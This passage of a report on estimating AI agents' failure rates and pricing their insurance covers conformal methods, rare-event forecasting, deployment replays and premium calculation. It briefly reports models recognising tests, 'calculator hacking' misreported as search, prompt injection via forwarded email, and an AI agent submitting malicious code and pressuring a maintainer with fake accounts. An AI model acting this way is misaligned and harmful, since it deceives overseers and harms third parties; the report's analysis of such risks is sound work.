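With 999 cases and 49 large errors, the estimate is 5 per cent. The formula adds 1 to count the new case as a possible failure, which makes the estimate slightly cautious. For the customer-service agent it gives 13/3,001, or 0.43 per cent, compared with 0.40 from ordinary counting, so it adds little on a pass-or-fail test. It is also less cautious than a confidence interval, because it errs on the high side only on average over many possible calibration sets, and the estimate from any one set can be too low. If a test of 3,000 conversations found no failures, the estimate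 would be about 0.03 per cent, a third of the limit from the rule of three.

Singh and colleagues checked the method on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true failure rate. The outcomes averaged about 85, and a prediction counted as a failure if it missed by more than 10. They fitted four kinds of model to datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases, repeated each experiment 100 times with different splits of the data, and compared three versions of conformal prediction. On average, all three versions overestimated the failure rate for every model and dataset size. Jackknife+, which retrains the model with each case left out in turn, came closest to the true rate. The split version's estimates varied more between repetitions.

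They then changed the mix of inputs between calibration and use. With a small change, all the versions remained cautious. With larger changes, the standard versions began to underestimate the failure rate, which is the dangerous error for an insurer. Corrected versions, which give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new inputs, stayed cautious on average, but their estimates varied widely. The researchers also knew exactly how the inputs had changed because they had made the change themselves, while an insurer would have to estimate it.

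This was an early method, tested on simulated data with two input variables. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (2024) extends it to models that choose between categories. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers readers to both papers when describing the company's methods for pricing model performance automatically and in real time. The 2023 experiments support the statistics behind such pricing, but they compared estimates with the true values in simulated data, not insured losses.

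A related method controls average losses instead of failure rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a system with a setting that makes it more or less cautious. The customer-service agent, for example, might hand a conversation to staff whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. The method picks the least cautious setting at which

(n × average calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target loss

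where B is the largest loss that one case can cause. On images of gut polyps, they aimed to miss no more than 10 per cent of each polyp's pixels on average, and missed 9.87 per cent.

B limits the estimate's usefulness to an insurer because the amount it adds grows with the largest loss one conversation can cause. If code caps refunds at $200, B adds about seven cents per conversation to the estimated loss. If one conversation could lead to a $5 million data breach, B adds almost $1,700, and no useful target would be achievable. An underwriter therefore needs some way to estimate the risk of rare and very expensive failures that the test did not contain.

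### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to predict failures in use by extrapolating from test results. A query that produced a safe reply in the test could still produce a harmful one, and they call the chance of this the elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies or, if they specify one harmful reply in advance, by computing the probability that the model assigns to it. These estimates show how close each query came to producing a failure, even if the test found none.

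The forecast uses only the riskiest queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests how the highest value should grow as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

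They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same, so the riskiest query in 10,000 would have a 0.2 per cent chance, the riskiest in 100,000 a 1.7 per cent chance, and the riskiest in a million a 6.5 per cent chance.

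In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specified harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

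These results are less reassuring than they look, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but they matter to an insurer, who multiplies those probabilities by millions of conversations. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies and checked them for a dangerous keyword, and the average error was only about 1.5-fold.

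The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, that the line stays straight far beyond the data, and that ten queries are enough to fix its slope. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

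Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the line bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. The worst underestimates can come from a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 includes a forwarded email with hidden instructions for the customer-service agent. A test of 3,000 conversations has a 3 per cent chance of containing one, while a million real conversations will contain about ten. A forecast based on ordinary conversations can't predict the resulting failures if those conversations carry no information about how the agent handles such emails.

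### Making rare failures easier to count

Angell and colleagues avoid extrapolating across queries by making failures more common and then correcting for it. They alter a model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful reply that the altered model was 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure a failure rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

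In the same experiments, Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would comply from less than one in a million to 19 per cent. A tester who tries only one wording of each request could therefore misjudge the chance of compliance by several orders of magnitude.

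Reichherzer and colleagues, whose coding model showed no failures in 2,000 trials, start instead by comparing a model before and after safety training. They push the trained model back towards its old behaviour until failures become common, then use the results to estimate how rare failures are without that push. With about 1,000 graded replies per estimate, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. On two of the harder coding tasks, one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. All of these results came from one small model that wrote short pieces of code.

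Two papers from 2026 address rare failures in language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets failures with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered and concentrate testing on half-written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

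For now, though, an underwriter could seldom use these methods on the customer-service agent. The methods of Angell, Reichherzer, Liu and their colleagues require access to the model's internals or its full word probabilities, which a company that rents a closed model usually cannot provide, so the developer would have to run the analysis and share it. The experiments also mostly concern single replies, while an agent can fail over many turns and tool calls.

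### Replaying real conversations

The best evidence on whether a test can predict failures in use comes from OpenAI, which forecast its own models' failures and then checked the forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. They graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the rates in real use. The whole study drew on about 1.3 million conversations.

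OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts from simulated deployments were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. When the rate of a behavior changed by at least half between models, the simulations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13.

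The replays found it harder to beat the simplest forecast, which assumes that the previous model's rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and did no better overall on the score that the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, the replays were more accurate in 8. An insurer with a good record of an agent's past failures may therefore gain little from replays while the agent stays the same, and much more when the company switches models.

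The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was 21 times too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

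A company could replay its own customer conversations in the same way, but it would have to imitate its order database and refund tool. OpenAI faced this problem with its internal coding agents and used another model to simulate the tools. Once that model had access to the original files and past tool responses, a judging model could no longer tell its simulation from the real tools. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra.

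An outside tester without access to company logs can use public ones. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Neither result transfers directly to the customer-service agent, because the ChatGPT study excluded business accounts and products built on OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A slightly rarer failure could still happen several times a year in an agent that handles a million conversations annually.

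### When use departs from the test

Even a very large test can mislead if the inputs change, the right answers change, attackers adapt, the test questions leak into training, or the model responds differently to inputs that look like a test. A larger sample can help with changed inputs but not with the other problems.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the right answer to each input stays the same. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 test conversations were about account changes, and all three disclosures occurred in those. The nine wrong refunds occurred in the other 2,850. The error rates are then 2 per cent for account changes and about 0.32 per cent for the rest. If account changes rise from 5 to 20 per cent of real conversations, the overall error rate rises from 0.4 to about 0.65 per cent, and the insurer should expect 6,500 errors a year instead of 4,000.

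The agent has not changed, so the tester can reweight the old results to match the new mix. But the 2 per cent figure is based on three errors, so its 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 5.7 per cent. Testing more conversations about account changes would narrow that range, while adding conversations in the old mix without reweighting would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong figure. If customers begin asking about something the test never included, the tester will have no results to reweight.

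Concept drift is a change in which answers are correct. If the company shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30, a refund on day 45 that was correct in the test becomes an error. The conversations may look the same as before, so weighting cannot correct for the change, and a larger sample graded by the old rules would repeat the mistake. The tester has to update the grading rules and grade the conversations again. If nobody tells the insurer about the new returns period, only monitoring after launch would reveal the problem.

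Attackers choose their messages deliberately. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts looks almost harmless in a test, but someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also change the wording, keep what works and share it. A larger sample would measure the success rate of known attacks more precisely, but the insurer also needs limits on repeated attempts and more red teaming as new attacks appear.

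A model may also have seen the test questions, or close copies, during training. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that after GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability, OpenAI built a private test from recently disclosed software flaws because public tests can leak into training data. The model also did well on the private test, so in this case the ability was real. If leaked questions had inflated a weaker model's score, testing it on ten times as many leaked questions would only have confirmed the inflated score. A company can cause the same problem without a leak if it adjusts its agent's instructions until the agent passes a fixed set of 3,000 conversations. The insurer should keep some test conversations private and replace them at renewal.

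A model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested, and this is the hardest problem to correct for. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It labelled 99 to 100 per cent of the records from conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. Replays therefore remove most of the clues, which is probably their greatest advantage over invented conversations.

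A good test result is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, although recognition does not prove that the model behaved better because of it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of test awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI also lists test awareness as a limitation in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. More trials would not make the result more informative, because the model could recognise every one of them.

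In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were switched off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, examines why the model pursued the attack. If a newer model attacked less often in the same scenario, it would be hard to tell whether it was safer or had only recognised the test.

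For the customer-service agent, the effect probably depends on the kind of error. An agent that misunderstands the returns policy will misunderstand it in a test too. An agent that skips an identity check to finish faster might be more careful if it suspects a test, or less careful if it decides the customer's data is fake. The insurer could check for this effect by comparing the agent's error rates on invented conversations and on replays of real ones.

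## How is a failure rate turned into a premium?

A test counts errors, but an insurer pays claims in money. To get from one to the other, an underwriter has to estimate how many errors become claims and what each claim costs, then add enough for expenses and bad years. Trout and colleagues combine these steps in a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

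The first three factors give the expected loss. Probability comes from performance evaluations, and severity comes partly from red teaming. Insurers usually approximate exposure by revenue or company size, but Trout and colleagues prefer to measure actual usage. Records of what agents do could make the price more accurate. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes a simulation in which prices that used these records differed from the true expected loss by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a flat price per product.

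The other factors in the numerator adjust the expected loss:

- System specification covers features that affect risk in ways that are hard to measure, such as how freely the agent acts and how strong its safeguards are. Trout and colleagues compare it to property insurance in fire-prone areas, where underwriters consider the slope of the land, the wind, and the brush near the house.
- Sector raises the price where errors cost more. An agent in financial services can cause regulatory action and market losses that the same agent would not cause in retail stock management.
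- The accumulation loading covers the chance that one failure hits many customers at once, which Trout and colleagues consider the most uncertain part of the price.

They propose no values for these adjustments, so the formula is closer to a checklist than to a method of calculation.

### A premium for the customer-service agent

The example is easier to follow with all three adjustments set to 1. All the figures are illustrative. A million conversations at a 0.4 per cent error rate produce 4,000 harmful errors a year. If 1 in 400 becomes a claim, the insurer can expect 10 claims, and at an average of $20,000 each they cost $200,000. If 35 per cent of the premium goes on expenses and profit, the remaining 65 per cent has to cover the claims:

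premium = $200,000 / (1 − 0.35) ≈ $308,000

This is about 31 cents per conversation.

The calculation already departs from the schematic formula, which subtracts only a profit margin. With a 10 per cent margin and no allowance for expenses, the premium would be about $222,000. That leaves $22,000 for profit and nothing for salaries, commissions or the cost of the test. The standard equation in *Chapter 10 Premium Foundations*, part of an open actuarial textbook, includes both kinds of expense:

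premium = (expected claims + fixed expenses) / (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

Variable expenses, such as commissions and premium taxes, rise with the premium, but fixed expenses do not. Testing is mostly a fixed expense, because 3,000 test conversations cost the same however many real ones the agent handles. Suppose fixed expenses are $30,000 per customer, while variable expenses and profit take 25 per cent of the premium. The customer in the example would pay about $307,000, almost the same as before. A company with a tenth of the conversations would pay $67,000, compared with $31,000 if the insurer reserved a flat 35 per cent of the premium. The lower price would barely cover the fixed expenses, leaving almost nothing for the $20,000 of expected claims. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that hands-on underwriting costs too much for small customers, and hope that automated tests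 will bring the cost down, as automated security scans did in cyber insurance.

Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent. In the example, nine of the 12 test errors were wrong refunds and three were disclosures of customer data, which scales up to 3,000 and 1,000 a year. Suppose the refunds lead to four claims of $2,000 each and the disclosures to six claims of $32,000 each, so the total is still 10 claims and $200,000. If the company adds a check that halves wrong refunds, the error rate falls from 0.4 to 0.25 per cent. The formula would then cut the premium by 37.5 per cent, but the expected loss falls by only $4,000, or 2 per cent. Halving disclosures instead would cut the error rate by an eighth and the expected loss by almost half. An underwriter should therefore price each kind of error separately and add up the results.

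The sector factor can cause a similar mistake. If the underwriter takes the $20,000 average from claims against banks, that average already reflects the cost of errors in banking, and multiplying it by the sector factor would charge for the same risk twice.

### How uncertain the expected loss is

The schematic formula takes one number for each factor, but the test results are consistent with error rates from about 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. That range gives an expected loss of about $103,000 to $349,000 and a premium of $159,000 to $537,000. The share of errors that become claims can change the premium just as much. The table shows the expected loss for different values of both, with the error rates rounded.

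| Error rate | 1 in 800 errors becomes a claim | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | $52,000 | $103,000 | $207,000 |
| 0.40% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.70% | $174,000 | $349,000 | $698,000 |

No performance evaluation measures the share of failures that lead to a claim, and figures from other fields vary too much to use instead. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) assumes that 1 in 50 cancers missed by a diagnostic system leads to a paid claim, in line with published malpractice records, but that only 1 in 1,000 false alarms does. The share is probably higher for driverless taxis. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites 11 liability claims against Waymo in 25.3 million miles, and counts 5.59 reported crashes per million miles in later data. That suggests roughly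 one claim for every 13 crashes, although the periods and reporting rules differ. For the customer-service agent, the company's own records of complaints and settlements over mistakes by human staff would be a better starting point.

The corners of the table exaggerate the uncertainty a little, since both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If the underwriter is 95 per cent sure that the share lies between 1 in 800 and 1 in 200, and the two uncertainties are unrelated, the combined 95 per cent range for the expected loss is about $75,000 to $480,000. A larger test would narrow this range, but even a perfect measurement of the error rate would leave it at $100,000 to $400,000, because the share would still be uncertain.

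Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, give uncertainty its own term in the price of a system that diagnoses Covid-19:

expected loss = number of users × (expected cost of known errors + vσ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the system's unexplained behaviour and v converts it into money. Ge and Zhu assume that σ² shrinks by about 40 per cent a year as people learn more about AI, so the premium falls towards the cost of the known errors. Pricing known errors and uncertainty separately makes sense, but Ge and Zhu choose the values of v and σ² rather than measuring them. Time alone also does not reduce uncertainty. An insurer that has watched an agent for a year may know much less about it the day after the company switches models.

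### Adding early claims to the test evidence

Once the policy is running, the insurer can start to correct its estimate. It should give the first few claims some weight but not rely on them entirely.

A common method is to describe the initial estimate as a gamma distribution, a curve over possible claim rates set by two numbers, a shape and a rate. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate. For the customer-service agent, a shape of 4 and a rate of 0.4 years give a mean of 10 claims a year, as if the insurer had seen four claims in 0.4 years. The standard deviation is half the mean, which roughly matches the combined uncertainty in the error rate and the share of errors that become claims.

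If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, the update takes one line. The insurer adds the observed claims to the shape and the observed time to the rate. After two claims in six months:

new mean = (4 + 2) / (0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 6.7 claims a year

The expected loss falls from $200,000 to about $133,000, and the premium from $308,000 to $205,000. The result is also a weighted average of the insurer's initial estimate and the customer's own record. Two claims in six months is a rate of four a year, and

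0.56 × 4 + 0.44 × 10 ≈ 6.7

Actuaries call the weight on the customer's own record, here 0.56, its credibility. The Society of Actuaries study note *Credibility* shows that the gamma calculation and the actuarial weighting formula give exactly the same result in this case.

The weight depends on how confident the insurer was at the start, and an insurer that is overconfident in the test will learn slowly from claims. If it had accounted only for chance variation in the test results and treated the 1-in-400 share as certain, it would have chosen a shape of about 12 and a rate of 1.2 years. The same two claims would then have moved the estimate only to 8.2.

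Late claims are a bigger danger, because a person whose data leaked in March may not sue until the following year. If only half of the claims from the first six months have arrived, the insurer in effect has three months of data, and the estimate should be 9.2 a year rather than 6.7. If the insurer had already cut the premium to $205,000 based on the early figures, most of that discount would have been a mistake.

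The updated estimate is also more certain. A cautious insurer might charge for the 75th percentile of the claim rate instead of the mean. Before the update, that percentile is 12.8 claims a year, which adds about $55,000 to the expected loss. After the update, it is 8.2, which adds about $32,000.

Jang applies credibility weighting to 648 crashes that Waymo reported in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin over an estimated 116 million miles. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles over 47 million miles. Jang gave that rate a weight of 0.46 and the four-city average of 5.59 the remaining weight, which raised the Phoenix estimate to 4.37. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, but over only 7 million miles, so its own rate got a weight of 0.12 and its estimate fell to 6.12. On these figures, a city needs about 56 million miles before its own rate gets half the weight. Blending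 was worthwhile because models that gave each city its own rate predicted a left-out city's crashes far better than a model with one rate for all.

Jang's forecasts for new cities are less convincing. They put the median crash rate at 0.68 per million miles in Miami, 0.98 in Denver and 1.18 in Boston, all less than half the lowest rate in the four cities with real data. The forecasts are probably low because they do not assume the software version that drove most of the miles, which had a much higher estimated crash rate than the others. An insurer that used them to price a launch with that version would charge far too little. Jang warns that each software release changes the insured risk abruptly, whereas human drivers change slowly. Early claims against the customer-service agent likewise count fully as evidence only until the agent changes.

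### Bad years, deductibles and limits

Two agents with the same expected loss can need very different premiums. Suppose that in 100 typical years, the customer-service agent's claims would look like this:

| Number of years | Total claims in each |
|---|---|
| 70 | $80,000 |
| 25 | $240,000 |
| 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $4,400,000 |

The average loss is $200,000 a year, but the insurer needs enough capital to survive the worst years. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 95 per cent level is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of years, here ($4,000,000 + $4,400,000) / 5, or $1.68 million. For an agent that cost exactly $200,000 every year, CVaR would also be $200,000.

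Older pricing methods ignored this difference. IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing* describes a premium equal to the expected loss plus a fixed margin, often 2.5 or 5 per cent, with no charge for capital. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki add one:

premium = (1 + μ) × expected payments + r × (CVaR of payments − expected payments)

μ is the ordinary loading for expenses and profit. In the example it is 0.54, because 35 per cent of the premium equals 54 per cent of the expected loss. r is the yearly cost of holding capital against bad years, for which they use the 6 per cent rate in the EU's insurance rules. The tail loading on the agent is then 0.06 × $1.48 million, or $88,800. If the insurer's profit margin already pays for some of this capital, it should reduce μ to avoid charging twice.

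Deductibles and limits change both parts of the price. A deductible is the amount the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. In the table, a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit apply to each year's total claims.

| Cover | Average payment | CVaR of payments | Price before tail loading | Tail loading | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deductible or limit | $200,000 | $1,680,000 | $307,700 | $88,800 | $396,500 |
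| Deductible only | $150,000 | $1,630,000 | $230,800 | $88,800 | $319,600 |
| Limit only | $166,000 | $1,000,000 | $255,400 | $50,000 | $305,400 |
| Both | $116,500 | $960,000 | $179,200 | $50,600 | $229,800 |

The deductible cuts the insurer's average payment by a quarter but leaves the tail loading unchanged, because the insurer saves the same $50,000 in good and bad years. The limit cuts the tail loading by 44 per cent but leaves the customer to pay $3.4 million in the worst year.

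The weakest number in this calculation is the 1 per cent chance of a $4.4 million year. If that chance were 2 per cent, and the chance of a $1 million year were one percentage point lower to compensate, the premium for cover without a deductible or limit would rise from $396,500 to about $488,000. A test of 3,000 conversations cannot show whether the chance of a $4.4 million year is 1 or 2 per cent. Insurers with long records take unusually large losses out of the data and add back an estimate of their long-run average cost, but for AI that estimate has to come from scenarios. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies that buy AI cover, adds a separate load for stress losses and includes a tail-pricing multiplier of 2.56. A multiplier of that size could easily affect the final price more than the measured error rate does.

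Deductibles also reduce moral hazard. Ge and Zhu show that a company will take a precaution only if it costs less than it saves the company on the losses it still bears. Suppose a staff review of large refunds costs $50,000 a year and prevents $80,000 of losses. An uninsured company would pay for it. If an insurer covers half of every loss, the company saves only $40,000 and has a reason to stop the review. The insurer can make the company bear more of each loss, or offer a premium discount of more than $10,000 for keeping the review.

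### Discounts for safeguards

Such discounts are common in other lines of insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give up to 25 per cent off for excellent security. On the agent's $308,000 premium, 25 per cent would be worth $77,000 a year, enough to pay for substantial safeguards. Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer a menu of discounts so that each company can choose the measures worth their cost. Strict controls that make sense in finance may be excessive elsewhere.

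The system specification factor makes it easy to count a safeguard twice. If the customer-service agent's reply filter was on during the test, the 0.4 per cent error rate already includes the filter's benefit, and a further discount would count that benefit again. Discounts make more sense for measures that the test could not capture, such as a rehearsed shutdown plan or a limit on how many refunds the agent can issue in an hour. These mostly reduce the size of a loss rather than the number of errors.

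An insurer could instead test the agent with and without a safeguard, but small tests cannot support discounts of ordinary size. A fall in the error rate from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent would justify a 25 per cent discount, but the insurer would need about 55,000 separate conversations in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 3,000 in each, the insurer would usually miss the improvement, so most early discounts will depend on judgement.

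### Rating schedules

A rating schedule makes that judgement consistent by scoring every applicant on the same scale. Trout and colleagues point to the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which rates how well American communities can fight fires. It comes from ISO, which also drafted the generative-AI exclusions.

ISO's *Items Considered in the FSRS* lists a maximum of 105.5 points for a community's fire protection: 50 for the fire department, 40 for the water supply, 10 for emergency communications, and 5.5 for fire prevention and education. These include up to 15 points for the number of firefighters available, 9 for their training, and 7 for the inspection and flow-testing of hydrants. The score determines a class from 1 to 10. In the guide from NC OSFM, the North Carolina fire marshal's office, 90 points or more earns Class 1 and fewer than 10 points means Class 10, though some classes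 also have minimum requirements that a community must meet whatever its score. ISO notes that insurers generally charge less for fire cover in better-protected communities.

The schedule also subtracts points when the fire department and the water supply score very differently. Simply adding the two scores would not reflect that even an excellent fire department can do little without water.

Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents, based on how current an agent's safeguards are, how good its monitoring is, how it performed under stress tests, and how well the company manages it. A deduction for imbalance would be worth copying, so that a high monitoring score does not hide a company's inability to stop its agent quickly as losses grow.

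The evidence that such scores predict losses is weaker than Trout and colleagues suggest. They write that the fire and building-code discounts "exist because the schedules work", and cite a finding that updated building codes save $11 for every $1 spent. That finding supports building codes but doesn't show that a schedule's points predict losses. Verisk (2019), in a slide presentation, claims a "proven statistical correlation" between better fire classes and lower property losses, but Verisk owns ISO and sells the classifications. The fire schedule descends from one published in 1915, so insurers have had a century to check it against real fires, but the first points for AI agents would be educated guesses. Companies would go for the points that cost least to earn. Insurers would need to record claims by score from the start to find out which points are weighted correctly.

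### How one setting changes the worst losses

An insurer can require a particular setting as a condition of cover instead of rewarding a safeguard. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose this for classifiers, which score each case and flag those above a decision threshold. With a lower threshold, a classifier misses fewer real cases but raises more false alarms.

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the customer-service agent can estimate its own chance, p, of making a harmful error in a conversation, and hands the customer to staff when p is too high. An unnecessary handover wastes $5 of staff time. A harmful error costs $50 on average, since 1 in 400 leads to a $20,000 claim. Handing over is worthwhile when

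p × $50 > (1 − p) × $5

which means when p is above 5/55, or about 9 per cent. In a bad year, when errors cost ten times as much, the threshold drops to 5/505, or about 1 per cent. A company that simply maximised accuracy would ignore these costs and hand over only when p exceeded 50 per cent.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove that the same rule minimises CVaR if the costs come from the worst scenarios instead of the average ones. They also prove that using the accuracy-maximising threshold adds tail risk, which grows at least with the square of the distance between that threshold and the best one.

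They illustrate this with AI that reads mammograms for routine screening and for diagnosing women with symptoms or suspicious scans. Because there is no history of lawsuits over such systems, they simulated 1,000 scenarios based on malpractice and treatment costs. On average, a missed cancer costs about 10 times as much as a false alarm, but in the worst scenarios it costs 82 times as much in screening and 44 times as much in diagnosis.

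| Use and aim of the threshold | Examinations flagged | Cancers found | CVaR above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, highest accuracy | 0.01% | about 1% | 77% |
| Screening, lowest expected loss | 0.8% | 16% | 51% |
| Screening, lowest CVaR | 15.9% | 67% | 0 |
| Diagnosis, highest accuracy | 11.9% | 61% | 297% |
| Diagnosis, lowest expected loss | 36.8% | 86% | 74% |
| Diagnosis, lowest CVaR | 71.0% | 98% | 0 |

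The 77 per cent figure is a comparison with a system nobody would use. Only 0.8 per cent of the women screened have cancer, so the most accurate policy is to call almost everyone healthy. The diagnostic results are more informative because they show that a threshold with respectable accuracy can carry four times the necessary tail risk.

The proposed contract pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. It requires the service to use the threshold with the lowest CVaR and does not cover decisions made at any other. The insurer checks compliance through a signed configuration, a log of the score and threshold behind each decision, and audits. The premium for a service that screens 50,000 women a year would be about $1.3 million, including a 15 per cent loading on expected payments and a 6 per cent charge on the tail. This is 24 per cent above the expected payments, similar to the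 margin in American malpractice insurance.

Whether a customer gains depends on its current threshold. A diagnostic service whose threshold maximised accuracy would gain the equivalent of 105 per cent of the minimum CVaR, mostly from the new threshold rather than the insurance. A screening service whose threshold minimised its expected loss would lose 4.2 per cent, because the harm from extra false alarms would outweigh the benefit it gets from lower tail risk. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore suggest letting some customers keep a different threshold at a different premium.

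Customers already at the required threshold gain 8.3 per cent in screening and 6.6 per cent in diagnosis. These figures depend on bank capital rules, which Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki use because no capital rule exists for AI liability. The bank rules include a 20 per cent reduction in required capital for insured risks. Without that reduction, the gain on their figures would be about 3 per cent in screening and less than 1 per cent in diagnosis.

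The same model can price human review. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that having a radiologist check every scan would halve the insured losses, with smaller savings for partial review. At the screening premium, the best choice is to review about a third of scans, which would cost about $64,000 and earn a discount of roughly 10 per cent, or $128,000. They also calculate when to renew the contract as the insured AI's performance decays. In screening, the best interval is about 25 months if the AI's measured ability to separate healthy from cancerous scans declines by about 10 per cent a year, and less than a year if it declines by about 45 per cent.

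Applying this contract to the customer-service agent would be harder. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki study yes-or-no decisions and leave generative AI to future work. They also assume that the insurer can see and enforce the threshold, and that the system's scores are a reliable guide to its errors. An agent that misread the refund policy but gave its answer the highest possible confidence score would never hand the conversation to staff, whatever threshold the contract required.

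## How does a performance guarantee work?

To price insurance for the customer-service agent, the underwriter had to guess how many errors would become claims. A performance guarantee removes the need for that guess because the payout depends on the errors themselves. The vendor of an AI system promises a measurable result, such as catching 99 per cent of fraudulent payments, and agrees to compensate customers if the system falls short. An insurer covers what the vendor owes. The customer has to show that the system missed the target, but not that anyone was negligent.

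Munich Re launched this kind of cover, called aiSure, at the end of 2018. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that few customers bought it at first and that Munich Re formed a dedicated AI team only in 2021. Most of the business comes from vendors, often start-ups that large companies don't yet trust. Peter Bärnreuther, a Munich Re underwriter interviewed in *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), described how a claim works when software misses a fault in a solar panel. The panel's owner reports the fault with evidence, the vendor pays the owner, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor.

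### How it differs from liability cover

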